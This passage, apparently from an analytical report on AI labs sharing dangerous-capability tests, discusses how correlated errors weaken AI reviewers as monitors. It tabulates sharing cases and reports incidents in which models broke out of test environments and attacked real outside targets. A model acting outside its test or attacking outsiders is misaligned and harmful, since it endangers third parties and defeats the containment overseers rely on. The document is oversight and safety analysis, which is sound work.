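AI systems may be even less independent than people, which matters because labs use them to mark answers and review transcripts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have all been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with this formula, in which k is the number of judges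 and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the errors of three models that forecast the answers to 568 questions. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If two testers each miss a danger 30% of the time, both miss it 11% to 15% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, and 25% of the time when the correlation is 0.77. These percentages are rough illustrations, since the original correlations concern the size of forecasting errors, not missed dangers.

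Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike. All three papers mainly studied models that are now old, and none studied dangerous-capability tests. Still, a lab whose AI reviewer has cleared a set of transcripts shouldn't trust a second opinion from another company's model very much. A human reviewer would probably be a better check, as would records of network traffic, which don't depend on anyone's interpretation of what the model wrote.

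### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases by what the labs pooled and which route to harm the pooling affects.

| Case | What was pooled | Route to harm | Was a test dropped? | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal cyber tests | Public test questions only | Models acting outside the test | No | Public code and a paper gave agents clues about the scoring |
| Irregular | A tester and its environments | Models acting outside the test | None known | One open connection exposed several labs at once |
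| AISI and CAISI | Testers, environments and some software | Models acting outside the test | None known; the institutes added runs | Competing labs' models could reach the same websites |
| The 2025 OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | Testers and results | Little effect on any route | No | Very little, because the models were already public |
| Assessors inside labs | Testers and some findings | Mainly theft of models | None known | Assessors could carry trade secrets between labs |
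| The Forum's agreement | Warnings and findings | Potentially several, but containment failures fit badly | None known | A recipient could leak or misuse a finding |
| SecureBio's biology tests | Questions and testers | Leaks of answers | None known | One leak or weak test affects several labs |
| The 2025 laboratory study | One human study of three labs' models | People learning dangerous skills | Possibly; one study may have replaced several | An unusually helpful model could go unnoticed |
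| The US nuclear tests | Secret government expertise, used to build a safeguard | Leaks of secrets | None known | Labs depend on one irreplaceable agency |
| The antitrust bill | Nothing yet | Potentially all four | No; it has not become law | Labs could secretly agree not to test |
| The planned standards body | Nothing yet; common rules | Mainly models acting outside the test | No; it has not launched | A bad rule would affect every lab that follows it |

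No lab is confirmed to have dropped a dangerous test because someone else had already done it. The laboratory study comes closest, because one group of participants served three developers, but nobody knows whether those developers would otherwise have run three separate studies. So there is almost no evidence yet for the most intuitive argument for sharing, that it reduces repetition.

Sharing has a better record of making later runs safer. In the model's terms, OpenAI's public disclosure lowered p for several labs at once, because it prompted the search that led Irregular to fix its environment. The disclosure also reduced independence only a little, because a lab can close an internet connection without adopting anyone else's tests.

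Biology offers the best chance to reduce d, the harm from holding materials. SecureBio's current arrangement achieves only part of this reduction because it licenses some of its tests to several labs.

Better containment at one tester wouldn't have prevented all the incidents. ComplexDiscovery distinguishes an unknown software flaw at OpenAI, a misconfiguration at Irregular, AISI's deliberate use of the internet, and an overly permissive list of websites in the test of Kimi K3. Although these faults differ, the models themselves can be a common cause of failure. Mythos 5 attacked real targets from both Irregular's environment and AISI's, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both the Hugging Face intrusion and the AISI incident. A model that is willing to attack outsiders brings that tendency to every environment, so labs can't remove this cause by hiring more contractors.

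### The numbers nobody has measured

There is no public count of the dangerous runs that all the labs and their testers do in a year. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 covers only its own runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Without comparable totals from other labs, nobody can tell whether a group of labs with fewer incidents ran safer tests or just ran fewer tests.

The harm from each run is even harder to estimate. The known break-ins did fairly little damage, but an average of past cases is a poor guide to the harm from a rare disaster. A single escape that shut down a hospital could outweigh thousands of minor ones. There is no public record of how often sensitive test materials leak. The assumption that thieves would find a shared set only slightly more tempting is also a guess.

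Nobody has measured how often dangerous-capability testers miss an ability, or how often two of them miss the same one. An organiser could study this fairly safely by training a model to have several harmless but well-hidden skills, then asking teams from different labs and contractors to find them independently. Like Knight and Leveson, the organiser would know the right answers, so it could count how many skills each team missed and how many of those misses were shared. The result might not carry over exactly to dangerous capabilities, but it would give labs a first estimate of β.

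Labs don't publish lists of the tests they decided not to run. If a lab accepts AISI's result in place of its own test, it could report which test it dropped, how many runs that saved and whether the two tests had different blind spots. Without such records, nobody can tell whether sharing has replaced dangerous tests or only added to them.
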